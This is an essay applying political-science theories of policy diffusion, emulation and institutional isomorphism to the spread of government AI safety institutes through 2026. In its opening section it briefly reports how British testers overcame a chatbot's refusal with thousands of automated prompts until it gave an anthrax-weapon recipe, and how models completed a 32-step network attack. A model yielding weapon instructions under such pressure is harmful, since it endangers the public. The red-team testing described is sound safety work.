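# Policy transfer and institutional isomorphism in the spread of AI safety institutes

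## What are AI safety institutes, and how did they spread after 2023?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain founded the first in November 2023. By late 2026, about a dozen other jurisdictions, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and Germany, had opened or announced bodies that resemble it in name, purpose or form. "AI safety institute" is the general term for all of them, but their official names vary. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, Germany has AISI Deutschland, and Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

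The institutes' main work is evaluating models. An evaluation tests either what a model can do or how hard it is to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026 describes how the British institute runs both kinds of test. To measure hacking ability, the institute tested models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and the models could finish it much faster. To test safeguards, four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer,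 which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

A government with an institute therefore has its own evidence about a model and doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework", Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, told the newspaper.

That argument doesn't require a domestic AI industry. Britain is not home to any major AI developer, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but people can use foreign models in Britain and attack British networks with them. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, makes the case for a country in a similar position. It argues that no Indian body is devoted to testing whether models are safe for Indian users and work in Indian languages, that the armed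 forces need tests run by someone other than a system's seller, and that a country that cannot test models may have to accept standards that others write. The argument about standards differs from the other two because a recognised institute might win a government a seat in talks on standards even if it tested very little.

A country without its own AI developers also has little influence over the companies whose models it wants to test. In September 2026 the British institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest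 generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all.

### The British original

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the institute in November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Other governments could copy four of the institute's features.

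Britain's AI safety institute has a technical staff drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says Britain built the institute from scratch to hire and operate like a start-up inside government.

Its mandate covers only advanced AI, also called frontier AI. The governments at Bletchley used "frontier AI" mainly for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) defends this narrow focus. It argues that existing agencies can deal with the effects of AI in their own sectors, but that frontier AI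 advances so quickly that governments benefit from a dedicated body to keep up with it.

The institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot block a release or fine a developer. Its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

Access to the models is also voluntary. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces the arrangement to commitments Sunak secured from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to let the government test their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute "highly effective" but point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, so its work depends on the developers' goodwill.

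None of these works ranks the four features by how easily another government could copy them, but the differences are large. Any government can write a narrow mandate and withhold regulatory powers, since both take little more than a decision. Hiring is harder, because some of the people an institute needs have offers worth millions from AI companies. Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission to test a model before its public release, and no government can grant it to its own institute while the system stays voluntary. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. The think tank admits that this evidence is anecdotal. If it holds generally, though, a new institute needs access to become good, but developers won't grant that access until it already is.

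### The adopters to late 2026

The table below lists the original institute and its adopters in rough order of announcement. "Disputed" means that sources disagree, or leave doubt, about whether the body exists, operates or counts as an AI safety institute.

| Jurisdiction | Announced | Operating | Official name | New or existing body | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | October 2023 | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025 | New, from the taskforce of April 2023 | No |
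| United States | November 2023 | February 2024 | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026 | New unit in an existing standards agency | No |
| Japan | By February 2024 | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | New, inside an existing agency | No |
| European Union | Early 2024 | May 2024 | EU AI Office | Grew out of existing Commission structures | Yes: it is a regulator |
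| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | New, inside a ministry | No |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute | New, under an existing research institute | No |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, in a centre dating from June 2022 | Singapore AI Safety Institute, formerly the Digital Trust Centre | Existing | In part: early evidence of its work was thin |
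| France | July 2024, as the AI Evaluation Center | January 2025, in its present form | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | Two existing bodies ran the 2024 centre | In part: stronger emphasis on innovation |
| China | By September 2024 | Unclear | Chinese AI Safety Network | Grouping of existing organisations | Yes: weak government links |
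| India | January 2025 | Not by autumn 2026 | IndiaAI Safety Institute | New hub linking existing institutions | Yes: not yet running |
| Australia | November 2025 | By May 2026 | Australian AI Safety Institute | New, inside a ministry | No |
| Germany | June 2026 | August 2026 | AISI Deutschland | Two existing agencies form the core | In part: scope unsettled |
| Malaysia | 2026 | No start date found | Malaysian AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Yes: overlaps with another new body |
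| Kenya | No institute announced | None | None | None | Yes: Network membership only |

Some of these dates depend on which event counts as the start. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) puts the American launch in February 2024, three months after the announcement. OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) dates the announcement of Canada's institute to November 2024, although the government had already promised an institute and C$50 million that April. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Australian government said in November 2025 that it expected its institute to be operational in early 2026. The strongest evidence that the institute existed by May 2026 is the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, which announced an agreement between the British and Australian institutes,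 signed on 25 May 2026.

Germany is the latest large adopter. Its government formally decided to establish an institute on 8 June 2026. That August, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still described the institute's scope as unsettled. The institute began work in Berlin at the end of the month, with the federal network regulator and the federal cybersecurity agency as its core (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026).

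Researchers disagree most openly about whether the EU AI Office is an AI safety institute. The Centre for Future Generations says it is not. The office enforces the EU's AI Act and has the broadest remit of any body in the group. According to the think tank, the Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute only later, when governments agreed to form an international network of such bodies (the Network). Araujo and colleagues count it as one, though a distinct one, because it has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU alongside the national institutes. Both descriptions are accurate. They differ on whether a safety institute must lack regulatory power or only typically does, and the word "usually" in the definition above allows the office to be included.

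It is unclear whether China and India have working AI safety institutes. The New York Times report lists both countries among those that "have formed similar institutes". But Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network, which had no website in Chinese, and they could not tell whether its members would have done the projects on its English site without the Network. India's government announced its institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. The Hindustan Times piece argues that the country has no working institute.

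Malaysia's government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute on the same day as AI Malaysia Berhad, a new national AI agency that is also meant to act as the country's "AI Security Institute". It is unclear how the two will divide the work. Kenya has joined the Network without announcing an institute of its own.

Several other candidates do not qualify for a row in the table. In November 2026, the Dutch government was still looking into whether to set up an institute, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). The ASEAN AI Safety Network, whose secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, appears to be a regional platform for cooperation and capacity-building, based on the minister's description in Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). All Tech Is Human also names Brazil and Israel among the newer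 adopters, but no other source consulted confirms this.

Published totals therefore differ. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions in October 2024. The New York Times report lists nine countries but omits South Korea, whose institute had been open for well over a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up such organisations, but the link they cite leads to the British government's May 2024 announcement of the Network, in which Britain's partners were nine countries and the EU. Those partners had promised to cooperate, but not all of them had institutes. Italy had published no substantial plans when the Centre for Future Generations made its comparison later that year, and Germany had no institute until two years after the announcement. By the dates in the table, nine national bodies, including Britain's, had begun work by late 2026. Adding every disputed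 case brings the total to fourteen.

### The "first wave" and the open question

The most careful early attempt to classify these bodies is a brief by Araujo and colleagues, published in October 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They identify a "first wave" of only the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three are technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centres on safety evaluations. Three core functions support these evaluations and other activities: research, standards, and cooperation between governments, industry and society. Araujo and colleagues judge that the British process that culminated in the Bletchley summit "heavily influenced" all three institutes.

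Whether a body belongs to the first wave depends on its characteristics as well as when it was founded. The EU AI Office appeared at about the same time but falls outside the wave. Canada and Singapore looked potentially similar to the first-wave countries, but there was too little information to tell. The paper suggests, based on France's interest in innovation, that a second wave might follow, with more emphasis on the benefits of AI and more appeal to developing countries. All Tech Is Human uses "second wave" more loosely, for any countries that came later, so the two accounts can't be compared directly.

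Araujo and colleagues called the emergence of the institutes "an interesting policy phenomenon" because the institutes were one of the first AI governance models, and perhaps the first, that different governments had adopted in a similar form. They treated explaining this as beyond the scope of their brief. The Centre for Future Generations also left open why the institutes have the goals they do, but suggested that countries had competed to found them because each wanted to shape international AI governance in its own way.

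Politicians' statements in 2026 don't settle whether governments copied the institute for what it does or for how having one looks. In April, after the British institute had shown that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many other countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but a government that approached Britain for that reason would be copying a method that had just produced a result. In September the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, backed an institute for the Netherlands. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that he wanted his country to have one "just like other European countries". The phrase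 is the news agency's, so it is weak evidence of his reasons, but it describes a different motive, which is to have an institute because neighbouring countries have one.

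## How do political scientists explain why governments copy one another?

Governments can end up with similar institutions without copying one another. When a new technology alarms all of them at once, several may independently choose the same response. Political scientists therefore speak of policy diffusion only when one government's choice changes the likelihood that others make the same choice. *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) describes four ways this can happen: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. It contrasts these with the simpler possibility that each government decided alone.

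Governments could plausibly have created AI safety institutes in response to the same worries, without copying one another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months ministers in many capitals had the same concerns about it. The institutes' shared name doesn't prove copying. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) studied the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use. They compared which of 23 kinds of information each register asked for, and found no significant sign that registers grew more alike over time or clustered by region. The registers did share a core of basic descriptive fields, but Das and Guha point out that such similarity can also come from similar administrative problems or from the small vocabulary available for describing an AI system.

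Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, the degree to which states' policies become more alike. He adds that researchers can study the abandonment of a policy in the same way as its adoption, so the closing of an institute could spread from one country to another just as the founding of one did.

Two neighbouring fields add to this explanation. Sociologists of organisations ask why bodies that do similar work come to look alike, and researchers on policy transfer study the people who carry policies from one country to another. The main works in all three fields predate AI safety institutes, so applying them to the institutes means extrapolating.

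### Learning and its shortcuts

A government learns when its officials look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it because they expect the same effect at home. Suppose a ministry is worried about AI-assisted hacking. Its officials would look at what the British institute had found in its tests, whether developers then fixed the weaknesses, and what the work cost. If they thought the results were worth the money, they would copy whatever had produced them, most likely the technical staff and the access to unreleased models, and change the rest as they saw fit. If the results looked poor, they would not set up an institute.

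Researchers can rarely observe this reasoning, so they often measure the opportunity to learn instead. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) studies how three kinds of antismoking rule spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The rules restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or made it harder for young people to get cigarettes. The paper measures learning by the share of a state's population that already lived in cities with the same kind of rule, because officials can learn more from a policy that affects many people.

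Shipan and Volden found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters of antismoking rules, but they warn that their measure of learning works best for policies that eventually prove successful. Antismoking rules fit that description, since cities seldom repealed them and public health researchers found that they could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants. AI safety institutes have no comparable record yet, so growth in their number does not by itself show that governments are learning.

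Some political scientists also doubt that governments often learn in this full sense. In the conclusion to *The Global Diffusion of Markets and Democracy* (2008), Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons argue that textbook learning demands more information, and better inference from it, than governments can manage in practice. They found stronger support for competition and emulation. If learning was too demanding for countries deciding whether to privatise industries, it must also have been hard for a ministry in early 2024, which had only a few months of the British institute's work to judge.

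The political scientist Kurt Weyland describes something between careful learning and blind copying. In *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007), which Meseguer and Gilardi (2009) reviewed alongside the book by Garrett and his colleagues, Weyland studied social reforms in Latin America, including the spread of Chile's private pension system. Officials wanted policies that worked, he argued, but they judged the foreign example by three mental shortcuts:

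- **Availability** drew their attention to a striking example close by, at the expense of other options.
- **Representativeness** led them to read too much into a short run of early success.
- **Anchoring** kept them close to the original design, even where conditions at home called for changes.

All three could have affected decisions about AI safety institutes. The Bletchley summit made the British example vivid to the governments that attended. Officials would have been generalising from very little if they took the promises Rishi Sunak had won from three companies as proof that voluntary access works. An institute would show anchoring if it adopted the British focus on frontier models even though its country had a more pressing problem, such as how chatbots perform in local languages.

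Weyland's shortcuts are hard for outsiders to distinguish from emulation because both lead governments to copy a policy early and closely. The difference is in the officials' reasons, since those who use shortcuts do consider whether the policy works but decide too quickly.

### Competition and coercion

When governments compete, officials respond to a rival's policy because it could draw something valuable away from their own country. They may do this even if they don't think the policy is good. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews theories in which countries compete for investment or exports.

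Shipan and Volden measured the same idea by dividing the total population of the surrounding cities that had no antismoking rule by the population of the city in question. If a town lies next to a city five times its size and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2. A ban is riskier for the town, because its smokers can easily eat in the city, while the town's restaurants offer the city's little competition. Cities with high scores should therefore be less likely to adopt a ban.

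An AI safety institute fits this logic only loosely. It usually has no power to regulate, so it costs companies little, and a government needn't fear that developers will leave because of it. The logic fits the EU AI Office better, because that office does regulate. Competition for investment might help explain why more governments chose a body like Britain's than one like the EU's, although a regulator is also harder to set up.

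Governments may compete for influence as well as money. The Centre for Future Generations wrote that countries had raced to found institutes because each wanted to shape international AI governance. On this account, officials who see another country gain a voice in talks on how to test models want one too, so they open an institute before the rules are settled and copy whatever seems to qualify a country for the talks. The theory fits influence less well than investment, because influence is harder to measure and one country's gain need not be another's loss.

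In coercion, a stronger government or an international body uses threats or rewards to get a weaker government to adopt a policy. Dobbin and colleagues mention powerful states and international financial institutions that threaten sanctions, or promise aid in return for policies such as free trade. The weaker government weighs the penalty or the reward and adopts as much of the policy as the stronger party is likely to check. In Shipan and Volden's example, the threat of losing highway funds pushed US states to lower their speed limits and raise the drinking age.

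Coercion can also stop a policy from spreading. Some American states passed antismoking laws that barred cities from adopting their own, and the tobacco industry promoted such laws to fight stricter local rules.

There is no public evidence that any government threatened or paid another to found an AI safety institute. But most of the leading models come from American companies, so the US government could in principle make access to them conditional on a testing body it approves of. The White House's reported request that developers withhold new models from British testers was closer to the antismoking laws that restricted what cities could do. Such a request makes an existing institute less useful and gives other governments less reason to found one.

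### Emulation

In emulation, officials copy an institution because states they respect have it. They want others to see their own state in the same light, so they create something that outsiders will recognise as the same institution. Shipan and Volden, who call this imitation, compare it to a child jumping off a garage roof because he wants to be like his older brother, who jumped first. Learning, by contrast, depends on seeing the consequences, as when someone keeps away from a hot stove after watching another person get burned.

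Shipan and Volden tested for imitation by checking whether a city was more likely to adopt a rule once its nearest larger neighbour in the same state, such as San Francisco for Oakland, had done so. They found an effect even after controlling for learning and competition, but it was shorter-lived than the effects of the other mechanisms. Larger cities were better at learning and imitated less. Shipan and Volden had expected the first result because larger cities tend to have bigger and more professional governments, and the second because these cities are already the leaders that others look up to.

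Germany, the Netherlands' nearest larger neighbour, opened an institute at the end of August 2026, and the Dutch prime minister backed one in September. The timing is consistent with imitation, but by then the British tests of Anthropic's Mythos model had given every government a practical reason to act, and one case can't show which explanation is right.

Dobbin and colleagues describe a broader version of the idea. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, trace policy norms to communities of experts and international organisations. A government may then adopt what people have come to expect of any modern state, without copying a particular country.

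Under the narrow version, governments should imitate a leader quickly or not at all, because officials who don't follow at once soon move on to other ways of resembling the leader. Under the broad version, pressure should be strongest on the governments that hold out longest, because a norm gains force as more governments comply with it. The governments that set up institutes in 2025 and 2026 are therefore less likely to have been imitating Britain, but they may still have been following a norm.

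### Myth, ceremony and decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation can win respect just by having the right structure. They started from earlier research showing that an organisation's formal structure, meaning the offices, posts and programmes on its chart, often had little to do with what its staff did all day. If the structure didn't coordinate the work, organisations had to have another reason for adopting it.

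The explanation begins with a shared belief that a particular structure is the rational way to pursue a goal, such as a personnel department for hiring. Meyer and Rowan call such a belief a myth, meaning that people take it for granted without checking the results, not that it is false. An organisation that adopts the structure gains legitimacy: relevant audiences come to see it as proper and appropriate. Legitimacy brings money and protects the organisation from awkward questions. An organisation without the structure looks negligent, so it has a reason to adopt the structure whether or not it helps with the work.

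In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, once people expect organisations to take safety seriously, firms need safety rules, safety departments and no-smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. An AI safety institute can protect a minister in the same way. If an AI system causes a disaster, the government can say it had taken the recognised precaution.

Names matter a great deal in this theory because the right label can turn an existing activity into a valued service. Singapore's institute, formerly the Digital Trust Centre, may be an example. The theory would predict that the government would relabel an existing centre, but so would the simpler explanation that the centre already had the right skills.

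The structure that impresses outsiders may get in the way of the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige, Meyer and Rowan observe, but gets less teaching for its money. They argue that organisations cope through decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure on display while letting staff work in whatever way the job requires. Managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. They keep goals vague and performance figures out of sight. Hospitals, in their example, treat patients and try to ignore how many they cure. Outsiders cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

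The theory implies that a decoupled AI safety institute would resist inspection of its own work. It would publicise its mission and partnerships but publish little about which models it had tested, how early it got access to them, or whether developers changed anything as a result. Secrecy alone wouldn't prove decoupling, since an institute that has got a model to produce instructions for making a weapon has good reason not to publish them.

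Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outputs are hard to judge, as in schools, research units and government bureaucracies. Only some of an institute's output is hard to judge. When an institute reports an attack that broke a developer's safeguards, the developer can repeat the attack to confirm the finding. But nobody can check in the same way whether the institute has made a catastrophe less likely.

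Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly. Staff who believe in the official purpose may work hard to achieve it, and confidence from outsiders can help them. A government that founds an institute for appearances could still end up with a useful one.

### Three pressures towards likeness

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or publishers, become more alike even though the people who run them are trying to improve them. They named three processes that produce this likeness, which they called institutional isomorphism: coercive, mimetic and normative. Isomorphism is a possible outcome of diffusion, but *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* notes that many later researchers mistakenly treated it as the cause.

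**Coercive pressure** comes from organisations that others depend on, and from public expectations. It includes informal pressure as well as the threats and promises that diffusion researchers call coercion. The Network could exert such pressure by admitting only one kind of body, because a government that wanted to join would then have to create one. This account fits the European Commission's decision to give its AI Office the duties of a safety institute when governments agreed to form the Network. But Kenya joined without announcing any institute, so the pressure can't be very strong.

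**Normative pressure** comes from professions. People with the same training tend to share a view of how to do a job properly, and they keep it when they change employers. The specialists who test AI models come from a small number of universities and companies. If several governments hire from that group, their institutes may run similar tests even if ministers never meant to copy Britain. The similarity would then appear more in methods and job descriptions than in official announcements.

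**Mimetic pressure** comes from uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell hypothesised that an organisation is more likely to model itself on one it perceives as successful when it doesn't know which means will achieve its goals, or when the goals themselves are ambiguous. In both cases it lacks a standard for designing something of its own, so it follows a respected example instead.

Governments that thought about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 were unsure how to reduce it. Most of the catastrophes they feared had never happened, so nobody could show that testing prevented them. A reassuring test result could mean either that the model was safe or that the testers hadn't tried hard enough. In the British institute's later anthrax test, for example, testers who gave up after the chatbot's first refusal would have recorded the model as safe. The American and Japanese institutes followed Britain's within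 about three months, so the first adopters had no record to study.

The goals were also ambiguous. "AI safety" can refer to stopping terrorists from getting help with weapons, protecting networks from hackers, or making sure a chatbot gives sound advice in Hindi. Britain chose to concentrate on the gravest risks. A government that wanted to be seen acting on AI safety had to decide what the term meant, and in late 2023 the British institute was almost the only example of how to do so.

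The conditions for mimetic pressure were therefore present, but uncertainty alone can't explain which governments copied, because every government faced it and most did not found an institute. Imitation might also have been sensible for a ministry that had no experts of its own and could copy a government that had spent £100 million on the question. The uncertainty has since eased in some areas. By 2026 the British institute had measured results on hacking that other governments could learn from.

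Governments can also copy one another without direct contact. In a 1993 article, David Strang and John Meyer argued that a practice spreads faster once someone has turned it into a general model, a process they called theorisation. A theorised practice comes with a definition, an explanation of why it works and a view of who should adopt it. Officials who have never seen it in operation can then adopt it from the description.

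Theorisation turns an account of what one country did, such as "Britain has hired researchers to test chatbots", into a description of something any country might have, such as "An AI safety institute is a technical government body that evaluates advanced models and does not regulate". Two texts from 2024 helped to do this for AI safety institutes. In the Seoul Statement of Intent in May, ten governments and the EU said that they would support such institutes, and in October Araujo and colleagues listed what the British, American and Japanese institutes had in common. All three institutes were open before either text appeared, so neither can explain the American or Japanese decision. A general description also leaves out whatever is hard to write down, so an official can copy an institute's mandate from a document but cannot gain a developer's trust that way.

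### Who transfers what, and how much of it?

Policy transfer is the deliberate use in one country of policies, institutions or ideas from another. In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), David Dolowitz and David Marsh organised the study of policy transfer around questions such as who transfers a policy, what they take, where they take it from and how much of the original they keep. Politicians, civil servants, pressure groups, think tanks, consultants, companies and international organisations can all transfer policies. They may take a whole institution, a single policy instrument or only a goal. They may also learn what to avoid from another country's experience.

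For an AI safety institute, the carrier might be a minister who attended the Bletchley summit, a think tank that published a comparison, or a developer that would like to deal with the same kind of tester in every country. These carriers have different interests and would recommend different parts of the British model.

Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer, which are easiest to see with imagined cases:

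- **Copying** is direct and complete transfer. A government would create a new body that hires like a start-up, tests only frontier models, has no regulatory powers and relies on voluntary access.
- **Emulation**, in their vocabulary, means taking the idea behind a policy without its details. A government might accept that the state should test frontier models, and give the job to its existing cybersecurity agency.
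- **Combination** mixes elements from several places. A government might take Britain's mandate and put the institute inside a standards agency, as the United States did.
- **Inspiration** means that a foreign example prompts a change but supplies little of its content. A government might read about the British tests and respond with grants for university research.

The term "emulation" can confuse anyone who reads both the policy transfer and diffusion literatures. Dolowitz and Marsh use it for a government that adopts the reasoning behind a policy without copying its form, while diffusion researchers use it for one that wants the form and cares much less about the reasoning. "Borrowing the idea" is a clearer name for Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, and it leaves "emulation" free to mean copying for the sake of recognition.

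How closely a government copies another's institute is not certain evidence of its motive. An official may copy the British institute closely because they have studied it and found it excellent, or because they want recognition from other governments. But motive should affect which parts are copied in full. An official who has learned from Britain will push for the staff and the access to models, which are expensive and hard to get, while one who wants recognition can copy just the name and the opening ceremony.

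### What does each mechanism predict?

The table sets out what to expect of AI safety institutes under each mechanism. The entries on the timing of learning, competition and imitation, and on the size of the governments that learn or imitate, come from Shipan and Volden. Those on decoupling follow Meyer and Rowan, and most of the others extend the theories to a case they didn't originally cover. Each row describes one mechanism acting alone, which seldom happens in real decisions. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that when a neighbouring city restricts smoking in its restaurants, it simultaneously offers a lesson, changes where people eat and sets an example.

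| Mechanism | Who adopts? | When? | What do they copy? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decision | Governments with the same problem, whatever others do | After a shared shock, such as the release of a new model | Nothing; any likeness comes from the problem | Work that fits domestic needs |
| Learning | Larger governments with skilled officials | Once results appear, and for years afterwards | The features that produced the results | Real testing, with changes if it disappoints |
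| Learning by shortcut | Governments for which the example is near or vivid | In a wave after an early success | The original design, with few changes | High hopes, then a poor fit with local conditions |
| Competition | Rivals for investment or influence | For as long as a rival has an advantage | Whatever secures the investment or the seat | Effort goes into the contest more than into testing |
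| Coercion | Governments that depend on a stronger one | After a threat or an offer | The features that the stronger party checks | Commitment fades when the pressure ends |
| Emulation of a leader | Smaller governments that look up to the leader | Quickly or not at all | The name and other visible features | A high risk of decoupling |
| Emulation of a norm | Governments that care about their international standing | Under growing pressure as others adopt | Whatever outsiders have come to expect | A high risk of decoupling |
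| Mimetic pressure | Governments unsure of their goals or of what works | While the uncertainty lasts | The example that looks most successful | Less imitation as evidence builds up |
| Normative pressure | Governments that hire from the same profession | As specialists change jobs and form networks | Methods, standards and job descriptions | Similar tests under different official names |
| Theorisation | Governments with little direct contact with the original | After a general description circulates | The features in the description | Similar mandates, with gaps in unwritten skills |

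## How can copying for legitimacy be told apart from copying for function?

Two governments can announce identical AI safety institutes on the same day, one because it wants the models tested and the other because it wants to look like a state that tests models. Both will say that the institute will make AI safer, so it is hard to tell their motives from their announcements. Researchers met the same difficulty with older kinds of public body, and mostly dealt with it by working out which governments should adopt first under each motive and then checking the dates.

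Here an institute's function means the work it officially exists to do, as opposed to the legitimacy it brings the government.

### Does need predict who adopts?

If governments copy an institution because it solves a problem, those with the worst problem should adopt it first. In 1983 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this idea to study how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced patronage, under which politicians gave city jobs to their supporters, with formal rules for hiring and promotion. It spread quickly in states that required it and gradually where cities could choose.

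Among the cities that could choose whether to adopt civil service rules, the reasons for adopting them changed over time. Tolbert and Zucker found that a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted the rules before about 1915, but not whether it adopted them later. They inferred that early adopters were trying to fix particular problems in their administrations. Later, they argued, people had come to see civil service rules as part of any properly run city, so cities adopted them whether or not they had much patronage to get rid of.

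That pattern fits emulation, but learning could produce it too. If twenty years of experience had shown that the new rules produced better clerks everywhere, cities with mild patronage problems would have adopted them as well. Local need would then have stopped predicting adoption, even though every city was acting on evidence. The link can also weaken for a statistical reason, because the neediest cities leave the pool as they adopt and those that remain differ less in need. The timing test is therefore most convincing when need stops predicting adoption before anyone has good evidence of results.

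Funding can also obscure why governments adopt a policy. According to *Diffusion of Civil Service Reform*, most federal programmes since the Social Security Act of 1935 have required the state and local bodies that run them to follow basic merit principles in hiring. Tolbert and Zucker's study covers the years up to 1935. A researcher who extended it to the 1950s and ignored the federal money could easily mistake coercion for emulation.

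Martha Finnemore applied a similar test to whole countries in *International organizations as teachers of norms* (1993), a study of the government bodies that coordinate a country's scientific research. Domestic need, the usual explanation for a new state body, did not explain the pattern of adoption. If it had, countries with more science to coordinate would have founded these bodies first. She traced the spread instead to the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), which taught governments that a modern state ought to direct its science.

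Her test depends on how need is measured. A country with few scientists has little research to coordinate, but its government may want a science ministry because it hopes to have more scientists. AI safety institutes raise the same problem. A country with its own frontier developers has models to test, but a country without them may need independent evidence even more. If countries with frontier developers adopt first, that supports the functional explanation when need means having models to test, but counts against it when need means lacking independent evidence. A researcher has to choose the measure before looking at the adoption dates, because almost any order of adoption would fit one of the two.

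### Can statistics separate the motives?

With enough cases, a researcher can jointly estimate the effects of need, pressure and other governments' choices. Gilardi (2005) did this in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* for independent regulatory agencies, which supervise an industry at arm's length from ministers. His data covered seventeen western European countries and seven sectors, including telecommunications, electricity and food safety, from about 1950 to 2002. Governments founded an agency in 77 of the 117 combinations of country and sector he analysed. For each year a sector had no agency, his model estimated the chance that the government would create one.

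Gilardi identified two functional needs that an independent regulator can meet. The first is to make the government's promises more believable to investors, who hesitate to pay for a telephone network or a power station if they fear that politicians will later change the rules. The second is to protect a government's policies from its successors when it expects to lose power. Both needs are weaker in a country where many parties or institutions can block a change, because policy there is already hard to reverse.

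If governments created agencies for their function of making policy harder to change, then opening a utility market to competition should have led to new agencies mainly where policy was easy to change. Gilardi found that opening the market raised the estimated yearly chance of a new agency from almost zero to about 10% where there were few political constraints, but the chance stayed close to zero where there were many. This is better evidence of function than a simple link between need and adoption, because a government that wanted an agency only for show would have had no obvious reason to care whether its constitution already made policy hard to change.

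The other influences were also large. A European directive made many governments separate the ownership of telecoms companies from their regulation, and in the years when they had to put it into law, the estimated chance of a new agency rose from 3% to 42%. To measure emulation, Gilardi used the share of possible agencies in similar sectors that already existed. With everything else held constant, the chance of a new agency was 3% when that share was 10%, 11% when it was half and 33% when it was 90%. He warned that only the comparisons within each set of figures mean much, since the absolute levels depend on how he fixed the other variables. He concluded that emulation had added to the functional reasons for founding agencies but had not replaced them.

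Jacint Jordana, David Levi-Faur and Xavier Fernández-i-Marín later extended this kind of analysis to 48 countries and 16 sectors. Their 2011 study treated both foreign countries and a country's own other sectors as possible sources for an agency's design. Similarly, a government could model its AI safety institute on its own cybersecurity agency, and the result may resemble Britain's institute even if little was copied from it.

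Shipan and Volden studied the spread of antismoking rules among American cities. When they tested imitation alone, a city's odds of adopting a rule were three times as high if its nearest larger neighbour already had one. When they added learning, competition and coercion to the model, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning from other cities. A study of AI safety institutes that tested only for imitation would probably exaggerate it in the same way.

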